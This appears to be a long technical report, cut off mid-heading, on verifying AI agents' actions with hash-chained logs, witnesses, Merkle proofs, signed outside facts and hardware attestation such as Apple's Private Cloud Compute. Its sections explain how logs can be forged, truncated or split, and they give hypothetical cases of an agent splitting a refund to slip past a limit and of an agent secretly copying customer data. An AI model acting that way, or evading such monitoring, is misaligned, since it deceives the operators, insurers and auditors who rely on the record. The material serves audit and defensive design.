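Tallam tested the core of this design with a simulated agent and simulated planes. One test ran 2,000 trials, each deleting one random record from a log. A plain hash chain detected 88.2% of the deletions, and adding a signed statement of the latest hash raised this to 100%. The plain chain, like BioFirewall's log, missed deletions of the last record, so the 88.2% figure depends on the length of the test logs. It is also a poor guide to an attacker's chances, because an attacker can choose which record to delete.

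### What replay can and cannot prove

A successful replay shows that the recorded decision follows from the recorded inputs and policy. If the shop's log shows an approved $450 refund under a policy with a $100 limit, replay returns a refusal, and the insurer knows that either the gateway malfunctioned, somebody overrode it, or somebody altered the record.

Replay doesn't show that the recorded policy was the one in force. A shop that ran with a $500 limit for a week could later write records citing either that limit or the proper one, with inputs chosen to match, and both sets would replay successfully. It would be better for the insurer to receive the hash of each policy before it takes effect, but the insurer would still need evidence that the gateway had loaded that policy. Replay also can't show whether the inputs were true, whether anything enforced the decision, or whether the log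 includes every request.

A decision can also replay perfectly when the policy behind it is wrong. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues gave 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law to two people, who agreed on every one, which is unusual and may mean the cases were easy. VeriWeave Govern matched their answers in 120 cases. In the other 30, it sent an action for review that both people would have allowed. Two established policy engines, OPA and Cedar, made the same number of errors, all of the same kind, when running equivalent rules, so the rules were probably too strict, and replay would reproduce all 30 decisions exactly.

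Gemma 4 31B, a language model that received the facts and summaries of the law, matched the people in 146 of the 150 cases. Gemma, VeriWeave Govern, OPA and Cedar never wrongly allowed an action. Gemma was the most accurate on this small set, but its decisions are the ones a checker has least reason to expect to reproduce by rerunning it, since Mohsenzadegan and colleagues regard its output as variable advice. An operator could let such a model gather evidence and leave the final decision to fixed rules, roughly as they recommend.

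### Facts signed by outsiders

Replay does not check the recorded inputs, which in the shop's case came from the shop itself. In Salfeld-Nebgen's *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), outside bodies sign the facts a rule depends on. The approach is modelled on controlled-substance prescriptions, where a doctor needs a valid licence and a drug-interaction check from separate authorities, and nobody examines the doctor's reasoning.

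Suppose the shop allows a refund only if the customer paid for the order and returned the goods. The agent tells a central program, the hub, that it intends to issue a refund. The hub replies with a random identifier for that refund and a list of the statements it requires. The agent asks the payment processor to confirm the payment and the courier to confirm the return. Each signs a statement that contains its name, the identifier, an expiry time and the facts. The agent passes the statements to the hub but cannot forge them, because it doesn't have the signing keys.

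The hub then checks the signatures against keys it already holds, and checks that every required statement is present, has the right identifier and has not expired. If these checks pass, it applies the shop's rule, which is written in Cedar and evaluates deterministically. It refuses the action unless the rule permits it. The insurer can later check the outside signatures and run the rule again. This is better than replaying the shop's own data, because the shop can't invent a returned parcel without the courier's key.

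A courier's signature doesn't prove a return. Staff may have scanned the wrong parcel, or a thief may have used the courier's key. Facts can also change after the signature. If the processor confirms at noon that nobody has refunded the order, the customer might get the money through a bank dispute at 12:02, before the shop pays. A short expiry time reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. An agent could also split a $450 refund into five refunds of $90, each of which satisfies the rule. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes that the method does not stop harmful plans in which each step is permitted.

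The value of the signatures depends largely on who controls the signers. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tries to release new software, and the three signers are a testing pipeline, a code-review system and a security scanner. Many companies run all three themselves, so an outsider would have to trust one party for all three signatures. The paper also requires a record of the rule applied, but its list of what a log entry contains does not mention a policy version. Salfeld-Nebgen has published a working proof of concept, but the paper gives no test results for it.

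### The state of AIREP's testing

AIREP has been tested more than the institutional proposal, mostly by Abak. The release of 9 September 2026 passed all 54 commands in its validation run. Its verifiers in two programming languages give the same results, but the same maintainer is responsible for both, so a misreading of the specification could affect both.

Abak also applied the format to Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from Nous Research, by studying its source code and constructing eleven artificial scenarios to test whether the four kinds of record could describe them. These included an approval that led to no instruction, an instruction that led to no action and an action that differed from the approved one. The scenarios do not show that Hermes Agent enforces its approvals or that anyone uses AIREP with it.

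Two outsiders have built software for the format. One of them, Emek Can Doğru, wrote a program that produces version 0.1.2 records, and both reference verifiers for that version accepted its output on the first attempt. The work also showed that the older specification was ambiguous about which bytes to sign, and records based on other readings failed verification. Version 0.2 had already specified the exact bytes.

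Joel Hillier of Certisyn wrote a verifier for version 0.2 and ran it on 18 test cases. Its results matched the expected ones in 17. In the remaining case, the verifier's settings listed the key as revoked, so the program stopped before checking the signature and reported that check as not evaluated. The expected answer in the test package was a pass. Abak attributes the mismatch to an error in that answer, which seems reasonable. However, the package included all the expected answers, so the test was not blind.

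These results do not show that independent implementations work together. That would require one outsider's program to verify records written by another outsider's program in the same version. Doğru's program writes version 0.1.2 and Hillier's reads version 0.2, and the versions differ enough that relabeling a 0.1.2 record would not make it a valid 0.2 record. Abak makes this point in both documents, and the project's criteria for a stable release require the missing test.

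Abak reproduced both outside results and maintains the public list of them. The claim that Doğru worked independently rests on Doğru's own account of the method. Abak signs both documents as an independent researcher, but the contact address on the companion draft is a Phionyx address beginning with "founder", which suggests a commercial interest. No outside firm has comprehensively audited AIREP's security, and the published tests do not measure its speed, storage needs or reliability in daily use.

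## Halo-record and Traefik: logs checked by an outside witness

AIREP's Witnessed class depends on an outside party that signs the latest hash of a chain. Halo-record, a small open-source recorder for AI agents, relies on the same kind of party. Brian Kuan wrote it after several years at Vanta, a company that helps businesses comply with security standards, and he is fairly frank about the chain's limits without an outside signer.

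The recorder runs inside the agent's program and writes one record for each action, such as a tool call, a model call or an approval. According to the project's page, *halo-record*, it chains the records with SHA-256 and the RFC 8785 canonical form, as AIREP does, and the first record has 64 zeros in place of a previous hash. Nobody needs a secret key to check the chain or to build a new one.

### Five refunds and a witness

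Suppose the recorder logged five refunds one afternoon. The third was for $450, which the shop's $100 limit should have stopped, and the shop wants to hide it. The hashes below are invented and cut to four characters.

| Refund | Hash in the original file | Hash a checker computes after someone changes $450 to $45 | Hash in the file after the shop deletes refund 3 and rebuilds the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
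| 1: $20 | 3f1a | 3f1a | 3f1a |
| 2: $80 | b27c | b27c | b27c |
| 3: $450 | 90de | 5e44 | no record |
| 4: $35 | 18f3 | c60b | d915 |
| 5: $60 | 6ab2 | 07a9 | 4e70 |

A careless edit fails the check because the file still holds 90de for refund 3, but the edited record hashes to 5e44. For the deletion, the shop removes refund 3, puts b27c into refund 4 as the previous hash, and recomputes the last two hashes, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The four remaining records form an unbroken chain, so the check passes.

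The project's page warns about deletion, but it also claims that a chain held by its own operator proves that nobody edited or reordered the records. That claim is too strong, because the shop could change $450 to $45 and store the hashes from the third column, and the altered file would still pass. Two commenters raised this objection when Kuan, posting as brian_kuan in *Show HN*, presented the tool on the forum Hacker News in July 2026.

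Kuan's remedy is a witness that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash, here 5 and 6ab2. The file with the deletion has only four records. If the shop adds a fake refund to bring the count back to five, the last hash still won't be 6ab2. The edited and rebuilt file has the right count but ends in 07a9. If the log has since grown to eight records, the checker recomputes the first five hashes and compares the fifth with 6ab2.

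A witness protects only the records it has already counted. If it collects the two values every hour on the hour, a shop that makes a bad payment at 2:10 has fifty minutes to rewrite the file.

The customer still needs a witness it has reason to trust. Kuan hopes to fund the project by hosting one, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. A commenter on Hacker News complained that no well-known organisation hosts a witness, and Kuan agreed, asking whether an audit firm or a standards body might do it. Kuan says the early users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying the tool out.

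### Merkle trees: short proofs about long logs

The witness can't tell from Halo-record's two values alone whether a longer chain still begins with the same records. If it held 5 and 6ab2 yesterday and receives 8 and a new hash today, somebody has to fetch the whole file and recompute the hashes to check that the first five refunds are unchanged. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs instead of in a line.

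With eight refunds, let L1 to L8 be the hashes of the individual records. The log's software hashes them two by two until a single value, the root, is left:

```
N12 = H(L1, L2)     N34 = H(L3, L4)     N56 = H(L5, L6)     N78 = H(L7, L8)
N14 = H(N12, N34)   N58 = H(N56, N78)
root of 8 records = H(N14, N58)
```

The log's operator signs the root together with the number of records. This signed statement is called a checkpoint.

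An inclusion proof shows that one record belongs to the tree behind a checkpoint. To prove this for refund 3, the operator gives the insurer the record and three hashes (L4, N12 and N58), without revealing the other seven refunds. The insurer hashes the record to get L3, combines it with L4 to get N34, combines that with N12 to get N14, and combines that with N58. If the result equals the signed root, refund 3 is in the log.

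Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records needs 20 hashes, which take 640 bytes at 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash. With a plain chain, the insurer would need the disputed record and every record after it, which could be a gigabyte at a kilobyte per record.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log begins with the same records as a shorter one. The witness kept the root of the first five refunds, H(N14, L5). When the log reaches eight refunds, the operator sends N14, L5, L6 and N78. The witness computes H(N14, L5) and compares it with the old root, then computes H(N14, H(H(L5, L6), N78)) and compares it with the new root. Because the same N14 and L5 go into both results, the first five refunds must be unchanged. If the shop had deleted refund 3, it could not find four hashes that satisfy both comparisons. For a log of a million records, the proof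 needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes, and the witness can check it without reading any refunds.

### One log, two histories

An operator can still cheat by keeping two trees. The insurer receives checkpoints from a tree without the $450 refund, and the tax auditor from a tree with it. Each tree is valid on its own, so each reader's proofs always succeed. Engineers call this a split view or equivocation. transparency.dev, which publishes open-source software for such logs, includes global consistency in its definition of a transparency log, meaning that all readers see the same log, but no proof about a single tree can establish this.

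The two readers would discover the fraud if they compared checkpoints. Two different roots for the same number of records, both signed with the shop's key, would be hard for the shop to explain. But an insurer and a tax auditor have no particular reason to talk to each other, so logs use witnesses. The 2025 FOSDEM talk *sigsum detecting rogue signatures through transparency*, about a log for software signatures called Sigsum, describes the usual arrangement. The log's operator sends each new checkpoint to the witnesses. Each witness checks that the new checkpoint extends the last one it accepted, then countersigns it. Readers reject any checkpoint that lacks countersignatures.

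One dishonest witness could countersign both histories, so readers can require signatures from several witnesses. Suppose there are three witnesses and every reader requires signatures from two. Two conflicting checkpoints would need four countersignatures in total, so at least one witness must sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. With five witnesses and a requirement of four, at least three would have to sign both.

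This arithmetic fails if the two readers use different lists of witnesses, because the shop could find one friendly witness for each. The countersignatures also need to reach readers without passing through the shop. A draft format for agent records, posted at the IETF, therefore defines a witness as a party that publishes its countersignatures where the log's operator can't control them.

### Traefik's Sovereign Trust Plane

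Traefik Labs sells gateway software that companies place between their agents and the models, tools and other programs the agents call. On 15 September 2026 it announced the Sovereign Trust Plane, a set of features that adds a witnessed log to the gateway. Help Net Security's article *Traefik Labs brings independent verification to AI agent governance* repeats the announcement almost word for word, so it doesn't count as a second source.

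According to the company, the gateway checks with the customer's policy engine before forwarding a request and enforces the engine's decision. Whether it allows or refuses the request, the gateway records the decision, the policy, and the person and agent that acted. It then commits hashes of its log entries to a Merkle tree. The entries stay in the customer's storage, and the witness receives only checkpoints and proofs. The customer can have a separate risk team or an auditor run the witness, even on a network with no internet connection.

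This would be a clear improvement on an ordinary gateway log for the shop's refused $450 request. Once a witness has countersigned a checkpoint that covers the refusal, the shop can't remove the entry or change it to an approval without detection. The shop can still delete its own copy of the entry's text, and the insurer would then know only that an entry existed at that position and that the shop can't produce it.

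Traefik Labs promised general availability by 30 September and met the date. Its release notes, *What's new in Traefik Hub?* (2026), list the transparency log, the connection to outside policy engines and the exchange of user credentials as generally available in version 3.21.0, released that day. The log had entered early access only sixteen days before. Customers can easily confirm that the product exists. Confirming how well it works is harder, because Traefik itself ran the reported tests of the credential exchange and of two policy engines, OpenFGA and Cerbos.

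The company's claims also vary in strength. The release notes of 14 September recommend the log for proving to an auditor that logs are "complete and unaltered". The announcement a day later claims only that nobody has rewritten or shortened the history that a witness has already seen. A Merkle tree and a witness can support only the second claim. In December, Traefik introduced a design for companies that run models at many sites. According to Help Net Security's *Traefik Labs adds policy-aware failover and audit trails to AI inference grids* (2026), every decision goes into one record that the gateway can sign. As Traefik explained in September, a signature alone doesn't protect the record from whoever holds the key. The record also identifies the model by the gateway's label for it, not by a measurement of its weights.

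Whether the log is complete depends partly on ordinary settings. Traefik Labs' *Logs and AccessLogs*, in a copy from June 2026 that predates the Trust Plane, describes filters that keep only requests that have chosen status codes or take longer than a chosen time. A shop that kept only code 200, which means success, would drop a refusal sent with code 403. If the filter runs before the hashing, the tree will be consistent even though the refusal is missing. Traefik advertises the audit record as unsampled, but that doesn't rule out filtering by status code, so an insurer should ask to see the filter settings too.

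Counting refusals by status code is unreliable. Since version 3.21.5, released on 21 October, the gateway has by default returned code 200 for some of the model requests it refuses, because clients that expect streamed text handle the refusal better that way.

The release notes also report that, until version 3.21.3 on 15 October, a component that enforces usage plans let requests through when it couldn't identify the application behind them. A witnessed log from the first two weeks of October could therefore contain genuine, unaltered entries for requests that should have been subject to a limit but weren't. Every proof would succeed, so a checker would have to compare the entries with the usage plans to notice the problem.

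### Certificate Transparency and SCITT

The method comes from the web, where companies called certificate authorities vouch that a public key belongs to a given site. An authority that issued a false certificate for a bank's site could help an impostor, and the bank might never find out. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* (2025) describes how the IETF responded in 2013 with RFC 6962, an experimental protocol for listing certificates in public logs, so that anyone could look for suspect certificates and audit the logs. The plan was for browsers to eventually refuse unlogged certificates, which would force the authorities to log them all. IPng Networks was setting up two logs, one with TesseraCT, a program built on Tessera, the open-source library that Traefik also uses. Apple keeps a public log of the software releases for its Private Cloud Compute servers.

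The shop's log lacks two advantages of certificate logs. Browsers can make certificate authorities log their certificates, but nobody yet refuses a refund because the shop hasn't logged it. Certificates are also public, so a bank can search the logs for its own name. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* separates checks on the log's operator from the search for malicious entries, and warns that people often do some of the checks and believe they have finished. In Traefik's design, outsiders hold only hashes. They can do all the checks on the operator, but they can't search for improper refunds unless the shop gives them the entries.

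A log can fail its checks without fraud. If a disk fault changes one stored hash, the operator may no longer be able to produce a tree that matches the last countersigned checkpoint. The witness then has to refuse the next checkpoint, and it can't tell an accident from a cover-up. An operator with something to hide might prefer to report a broken disk and start a new log. The insurer's contract should therefore cover what happens when a log ends early. An independent copy of the entries would help more than arguing about the cause.

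SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is the IETF's attempt to generalise the method. An issuer signs a statement about an item such as a software package. A transparency service adds the statement to a log and returns a receipt proving that it is there. Drafts from April 2026 cite the architecture as a working document, but later ones cite it as RFC 9943, a permanent IETF publication. The formats that would apply it to AI agents are at an earlier stage. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), which proposes a format for messages, tool calls and reasoning traces, is still a draft.

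*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) goes further by assigning the roles. The organisation that runs the agent is the issuer, and an "evidence custodian" with no financial or operational interest in the agent runs the log. Every action that moves money, changes a contract, touches regulated data or seriously affects someone must produce exactly one record. The draft is an individual proposal that expires on 15 October 2026.

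The record format handles refusals poorly. A record's outcome must be completed, failed, partially completed, reversed or pending confirmation, so no value covers an action that a control stopped. The shop would have to record the $450 refusal as "failed", like a refund that failed because of a network fault, or leave it out because no money moved. An insurer who wants evidence that the limit works needs to be able to distinguish refusals from network failures.

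Emirdag also writes that SCITT guarantees that two readers can't receive different versions of the log. The architecture requires this of the service, but the requirement doesn't give readers a way to detect a violation. *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), another draft posted at the IETF, objects that a log's consistency proofs refer only to the log itself, and that the service also sets each statement's registration time. The draft proposes, as an option, putting hashes into the Bitcoin blockchain. That would expose a record dated March but not anchored until October. It would do less against a split view, because an operator with two versions of the log could anchor both.

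### The event that nobody wrote down

Suppose the agent obtains another $450 at 3 p.m. on Tuesday and no component records it. When the witnesses countersign the log at 4 p.m., every inclusion and consistency proof succeeds even though the log omits the transaction. Kuan, Emirdag and Traefik have each built in a partial safeguard against such omissions.

Emirdag numbers the records from zero and has the custodian check the chain before admitting each one. This exposes a record that goes missing after it receives its number. But the operator's own software captures the actions and assigns the numbers, so an action it never captures gets no number and leaves no gap. It is better to assign the number when a request arrives, before anyone knows whether the result will be embarrassing. Traefik's access log has such a field, which counts the requests received since the gateway started. A refusal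 that a filter drops would leave a gap in the count, as a missing message does in HANSARD. However, the count starts again whenever the gateway restarts, each gateway keeps its own count, and the customer can leave the field out of the log. A payment that bypasses the gateway also gets no number.

Kuan relies on a schedule. If the vendor has promised a checkpoint every hour, the customer can see when one is missing and ask why. This detects a failure that stops both the recorder and the software that sends its checkpoints. It doesn't detect an operator who switches off only the recorder and keeps sending the old count and hash, because the same checkpoints would appear during a period with no activity. Another developer in the Hacker News thread has vendors commit in advance to what they will deliver, so that a missing item can be detected. Kuan replied that this misses anything nobody listed,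 which is the case security teams fear most.

The payment processor's books are a stronger test, because the processor keeps them for its own purposes. If the shop's log has five refunds for Tuesday and the processor has six, one is missing from the log. To match the entries, the insurer needs a reference for each payment that appears in both records. Emirdag's format has a field for payment references but allows it to be empty, so an insurer could require the shop to fill it in. The agent should also have its own account with the processor, so that employees' refunds don't end up in the comparison.

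The processor's records don't cover store credit, which the shop issues itself. Like Figuera's receipts, they can't prove a refusal, but they can confirm that no $450 payment left the shop's account with that processor, which is probably what the insurer cares about most.

A recorder on the only path payments can take would capture the 3 p.m. payment as it happened. Kuan put halo-record inside the agent's program instead, arguing that a proxy can't observe what the agent's own code does, such as reading a database or writing a file. This argument holds for a proxy that carries only model traffic but is weaker for a gateway that also carries the database connection. Still, no gateway can observe work done entirely on the agent's own machine. A recorder inside the program captures more, but it is part of the system under test, and Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can easily write false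 entries into a chain that still passes verification.

The log can't establish that the gateway is the only path, because that is a claim about network state. Control of the payment key may be easier to check. If only the gateway holds the key, an agent that finds another way onto the internet still can't make a payment from the shop's account. The processor can list the account's keys and which of them it has seen in use, but it can't tell whether someone copied the gateway's key.

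The processor could also take the role that browsers have in Certificate Transparency and pay a refund only if the request comes with an inclusion proof and a countersigned checkpoint. That processor would then pay no unrecorded refunds. It could check the amount as well, since it would receive the record along with the proof. The delay looks tolerable, and a customer waiting for a refund wouldn't notice it. Traefik's software accepts checkpoint intervals as short as a tenth of a second when it stores the log in local files, and about a second on the Amazon and Google clouds. The witnesses' replies would add a little to that.

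This works for money because another party has to pay it out. A commenter on Hacker News described a harder case, in which a vendor's agent does the agreed work with a verified log but also copies the customer's data for other uses. Copying the data requires no one else's cooperation, so no outside party will have a record that disagrees with the log.

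## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: devices that check a server before trusting it

A log can't show that a service made no private copy of a customer's data, so the best time to check the service is before it has the data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) works this way. Apple launched it in 2024 for Apple Intelligence features that need a larger AI model than a phone or laptop can run. The server has to read a request to answer it, so Apple can't use the kind of encryption that stops messaging companies from reading users' messages. Apple instead promises in *Private Cloud Compute* that the servers use the data only to answer the request, delete it afterwards and never expose it to Apple's staff. It also promises that outsiders can verify this.

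### From start-up to the first request

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a long email, and the phone passes the job to PCC. The server that will read the email, which Apple calls a node, measured its software when it started. In a typical measured start-up, the measurements of successive layers form a hash chain:

```
M1 = H(start-up program)
M2 = H(M1, operating system)
M3 = H(M2, software that runs the model)
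```

If someone swaps in an operating system that keeps copies of emails, M2 and M3 both change. The altered system can't change M2 back, because the layer below stored it in protected hardware before the altered system ran.

A start-up measurement doesn't cover programs loaded later, so Apple restricts which code can run. A separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, loads a list of the code that Apple has signed and approved for that node, and nobody can add to the list while the node is running.

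The node then signs the measurements with a key that its Secure Enclave protects. The signature must also cover the public key that phones will use to encrypt requests to the node. Otherwise a rogue server could present a trustworthy node's measurements alongside its own encryption key and read the requests it received.

The phone compares the measurements with a public, append-only log in which Apple lists the measurements of every production release. It encrypts the email only for nodes whose signed measurements match a release in the log. If M3 isn't in the log, the email stays on the phone.

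In RFC 9334's terms, the node is the attester, the phone is both verifier and relying party, and Apple supplies the reference values. The phone is also both decision point and enforcement point. Its enforcement is unusually strong because if an email encrypted for an approved node reaches the wrong server, that server can't read it. The shop's gateway, by contrast, protected the money only if the agent had no other route to it.

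The timing of PCC's check matters as much as the cryptography, because the device checks the server before sending it any data. An auditor who discovers in October that a server ran the wrong software in July can't take back the emails the server received in July. The device that runs PCC's check belongs to the person a leak would harm, although Apple wrote the software it uses to do so.

### What researchers can inspect

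The phone checks only that a release is on the list. Someone has to read the software to learn whether a listed release deletes emails. Apple promised in 2024 to publish the software image of every production build within 90 days of its log entry, or sooner if an update came out. A release that entered the log on 1 March could handle emails until 30 May before any outside researcher saw it. If a researcher then found that the release kept copies, the log entry would be lasting evidence against Apple, but users would already have sent their emails to it.

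Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, describes the tools for this work, mainly a research environment that runs the node software on a Mac with only minor changes. A researcher can check that the log is consistent, download a release, start it in a virtual machine, send it requests and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple also publishes source code for some components, including the program on the user's device that checks nodes and the filter that limits what a node can write to its logs. Apple offers up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that gives the attacker full control over what a node runs, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

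PCC has no reproducible builds, meaning that nobody outside Apple can compile the source code and get exactly the published program (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, 2026). The programs also lack the internal names that would make them easier to follow. Anyone checking what a release does has to work from machine code, which is slow, and can't assume that the source code matches it.

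### What outside reviewers have found

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the PCC software on a Mac and an iPhone and found that Apple's devices follow the published protocol, including the step that validates a node's attestation. They also found that the device doesn't notify the user when it sends a task to PCC, and that no setting keeps every task on the device.

The servers matched Apple's documents less closely. PCC uses two kinds of token to admit requests. A long-lived token shows that the device may use the service, and the device exchanges it for a batch of one-time tokens to spend on requests. The researchers altered the tokens on their own machines to see what the servers would accept. The same one-time token worked two to five times. A long-lived token from one Mac worked with a one-time token from another, although Apple's documentation describes a check that the one-time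 token came from the long-lived one. The servers also accepted a long-lived token whose signature the researchers had overwritten with zeros.

None of this exposed anyone's email. But the last result shows a limit of relying on the source code. Apple's published source checks that signature, but the check seems to be switched off in the running service, so even a careful reader of the source would have been wrong about what the service does.

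A release can also contain an ordinary bug. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described a path traversal flaw in PCC's code that earned its finder $150,000. In a path traversal, a crafted file path leads a program to a file outside its intended folder. When a listed release contains a flaw like this, its measurement still matches the log, so phones keep sending requests to servers running it.

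Meta's Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages on attested servers, had flaws that could have let an attacker get around the measurement itself. The security firm Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a 12-week review, eight of them of high severity. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the servers loaded a settings file after taking the measurement, so a malicious employee could have used the file to start a program that copied messages, and the attestation would still have verified. The attestation also contained no timestamp or nonce, so someone who broke into one server once could have saved its attestation and keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed both problems before launch. It fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues, partly resolved four, and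 gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones. According to Heise's *Writing Help*, this audit and another by NCC Group both concluded that the service's security still depends on assumptions of trust. The review dates from August 2025, and Meta has since issued two new versions of its technical description, *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025). Even so, the review gives WhatsApp users a list of specific faults found by a named firm, which is more useful than a general assurance that the design is sound.

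### Apple's software on Google's servers

Until 2026, PCC ran only on servers with Apple's own chips. On 8 June, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that it would also run on Google Cloud, on machines with Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip. These machines handle the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using software tools, while Apple's own servers remain in use. They run new models that Apple built with Google, using the technology behind Gemini. Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026) reports that by November the new Siri AI had been rolling out in beta for two months and Apple's most capable cloud model was running on Google's servers.

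The Intel and NVIDIA hardware provides confidential computing, which isolates a virtual machine from the host software that manages it, but Apple doesn't consider this isolation sufficient. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) summarises a June keynote in which Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, said Apple and Google had built a system that attests both the virtual machine and the host. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the fleet. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors.

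The second vendor is an improvement, because an attacker now has to defeat two companies' hardware to forge a measurement for one of these components. But the new arrangement also adds chips, firmware and suppliers, and a single hardware flaw might still leak the email directly. Apple's devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

Apple introduced these protections gradually. The June post says the Google servers would move towards the complete set during a summer preview. To judge how well PCC protected a request in July, a user would therefore need to know which protections were active on the day it was sent. Apple has promised an updated security guide later in the year.

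### A program that returns the right answer and keeps a copy

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), written soon after Apple first announced the system, asked whether Apple would eventually use it to train models. Attestation alone can't settle that, and *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrated why with a small imitation of PCC. The paper studied Apple Reference Image, a feature that certifies that a photograph came from a real iPhone sensor. For this feature, PCC has to read the raw photograph to convert it to a JPEG.

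Husain and Nguyen wrote two versions of a program that processes a photograph and returns a JPEG, and put both versions' measurements in their test log. One version kept nothing, while the other kept a gradient, the adjustments that one training example would make to a model's numbers. On 27 public-domain photographs, both versions passed every attestation check and returned identical files.

The gradient was enough to rebuild the 64-by-64-pixel image that the program had fed to the model, so the program had in effect kept a copy of the photograph. In a fully connected layer, a simple kind of model layer, the adjustments linked to one output are the pixel values multiplied by a common factor. If three pixels are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 and the factor is 0.1, the adjustments are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09. The adjustment to the layer's constant term is the factor itself, so dividing the other adjustments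 by it gives the pixel values. The largest error in any recovered pixel was 0.00000006. The gradient took up about 48 KB, the same as a 64-by-64 colour image stored at four bytes per colour value.

A measurement identifies a program, and both programs were on the approved list, so the result follows almost directly. It isn't evidence that Apple trains on users' photographs, and the experiment left out the defences that would make such training hard on real PCC nodes. Apple publishes its releases, so a researcher could find the extra code. A node discards its storage keys whenever it restarts, which makes anything saved on its data volume unreadable. Only log entries and metrics of types that Apple has specified in advance can leave the node.

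A secret copy would therefore need a way out of the node. For Apple Reference Image, some data does leave. Husain and Nguyen note that, under Apple's privacy notice, PCC sends sensor identifiers and selected photo metadata to Apple, which may keep some information as business records. The notice doesn't say that Apple keeps the photographs. A researcher inspecting this release would need to check which fields PCC sends and how much data they can hold. Husain and Nguyen recommend that services disclose what they retain and let outsiders verify what a program may store and send.

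Google's comparable service, Private AI Compute, will become harder to inspect in this way. It has so far erased everything when a task ends, but Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026) describes a plan to store personal context between sessions, encrypted with keys that only the user's devices hold. Saved data will then no longer be evidence of a fault in itself, so researchers will have to establish what the server saves and who can decrypt it.

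### Apple's answer to the root-of-trust problem

Apple runs the log, approves the software and writes the program on the phone that checks both. On the original servers it also makes the chips. If Apple listed a release that copied emails, researchers could discover this, provided that they and the phone see the same log. A false hardware certificate would be harder to find, because reading the published software would not reveal it. Apple could certify a key that it had created outside a real Secure Enclave, and whoever held that key could sign the measurements of a listed release while running different software.

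Apple responds partly through how it handles hardware. It takes high-resolution images of each node's components at the factory before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. It inspects the servers again when they reach the data centre. Several Apple teams compare data from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues a node's certificate only after these checks, and phones won't send anything to a node without one.

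Apple commissioned the accounting firm EY to audit this process. In the *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), EY gives its opinion that the controls were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. According to Apple's description in the report, members of three separate teams must attend the sessions where it issues certificates, and each node must pass five checks. The procedure also includes a check that the offline signing devices haven't issued any certificates outside these sessions, which is the most important control against a false certificate.

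The audit is decent evidence that Apple follows its procedure, but it covers a period that ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud. It also excludes the integrity of the AI services and the physical security that outside data-centre companies provide. Under a notice at the front, only Apple's management, members of its security research device programme and its enterprise customers may rely on the report. Other people, including ordinary iPhone users, may read it under certain conditions.

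The other part of Apple's reply covers the case where an attacker does gain control of a node. Apple tries to stop the attacker from choosing whose requests that node receives, an approach it calls target diffusion. A relay run by an outside company hides the phone's network address. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, a method called blind signing, so it can't later tell which user received which token. Apple's load balancer, the program that offers nodes to the phone, therefore can't identify the user, and the phone encrypts each request for only a small group of nodes.

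Suppose PCC had 1,000 nodes, one of them compromised, and each phone encrypted its request for ten nodes picked at random. The compromised node could decrypt about 1% of requests. A user who sent 100 requests would have a 63% chance of exposing at least one, so heavy users wouldn't be safe, but the attacker couldn't pick a victim in advance. Dittmar and colleagues also found a weakness in this protection, because a value stored with each one-time token allows anyone who has both tokens to link requests from the same device. Apple limits the risk by giving everything needed to link requests only to the node that handles the request, but an attacker who had compromised that node would have it too.

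Target diffusion also makes the false-certificate attack less attractive to Apple or an insider. A single false node would receive requests from users the attacker didn't choose. Reading most of one person's requests would require false certificates for a large share of the fleet, and each additional certificate would give the other teams or the outside observer another chance to notice.

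## TRACE: a governance record tied to hardware attestation

TRACE (Trust Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a specification for a record that combines a hardware attestation with the policy an AI agent ran under and the actions it took. An insurer who asks in November about a refund the agent issued in October needs all three to have been kept. A phone that uses Private Cloud Compute, by contrast, checks a server's attestation just before it sends a request and doesn't need it afterwards. OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing software for AI, developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, and introduced it in June 2026.

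On 25 August the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would provide neutral governance for TRACE. Who runs the technical work is less clear. In their announcements, the foundation and OPAQUE (2026) originally assigned it to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that both organisations later removed every mention of the coalition. OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, leads the project.

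The project's page, *TRACE* (2026), describes version 0.1 as a developer preview that may change in ways that break compatibility before version 1.0. The only implementation it names is the project's own Confidential MCP Runtime, which checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way for agents to call tools.) Neither August announcement mentions an outside implementation or an independent security review. Both report about 135,000 downloads of the reference library in ten weeks, but automated build systems also download packages, so the figure is weak evidence of how many organisations use TRACE.

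### The example record, field by field

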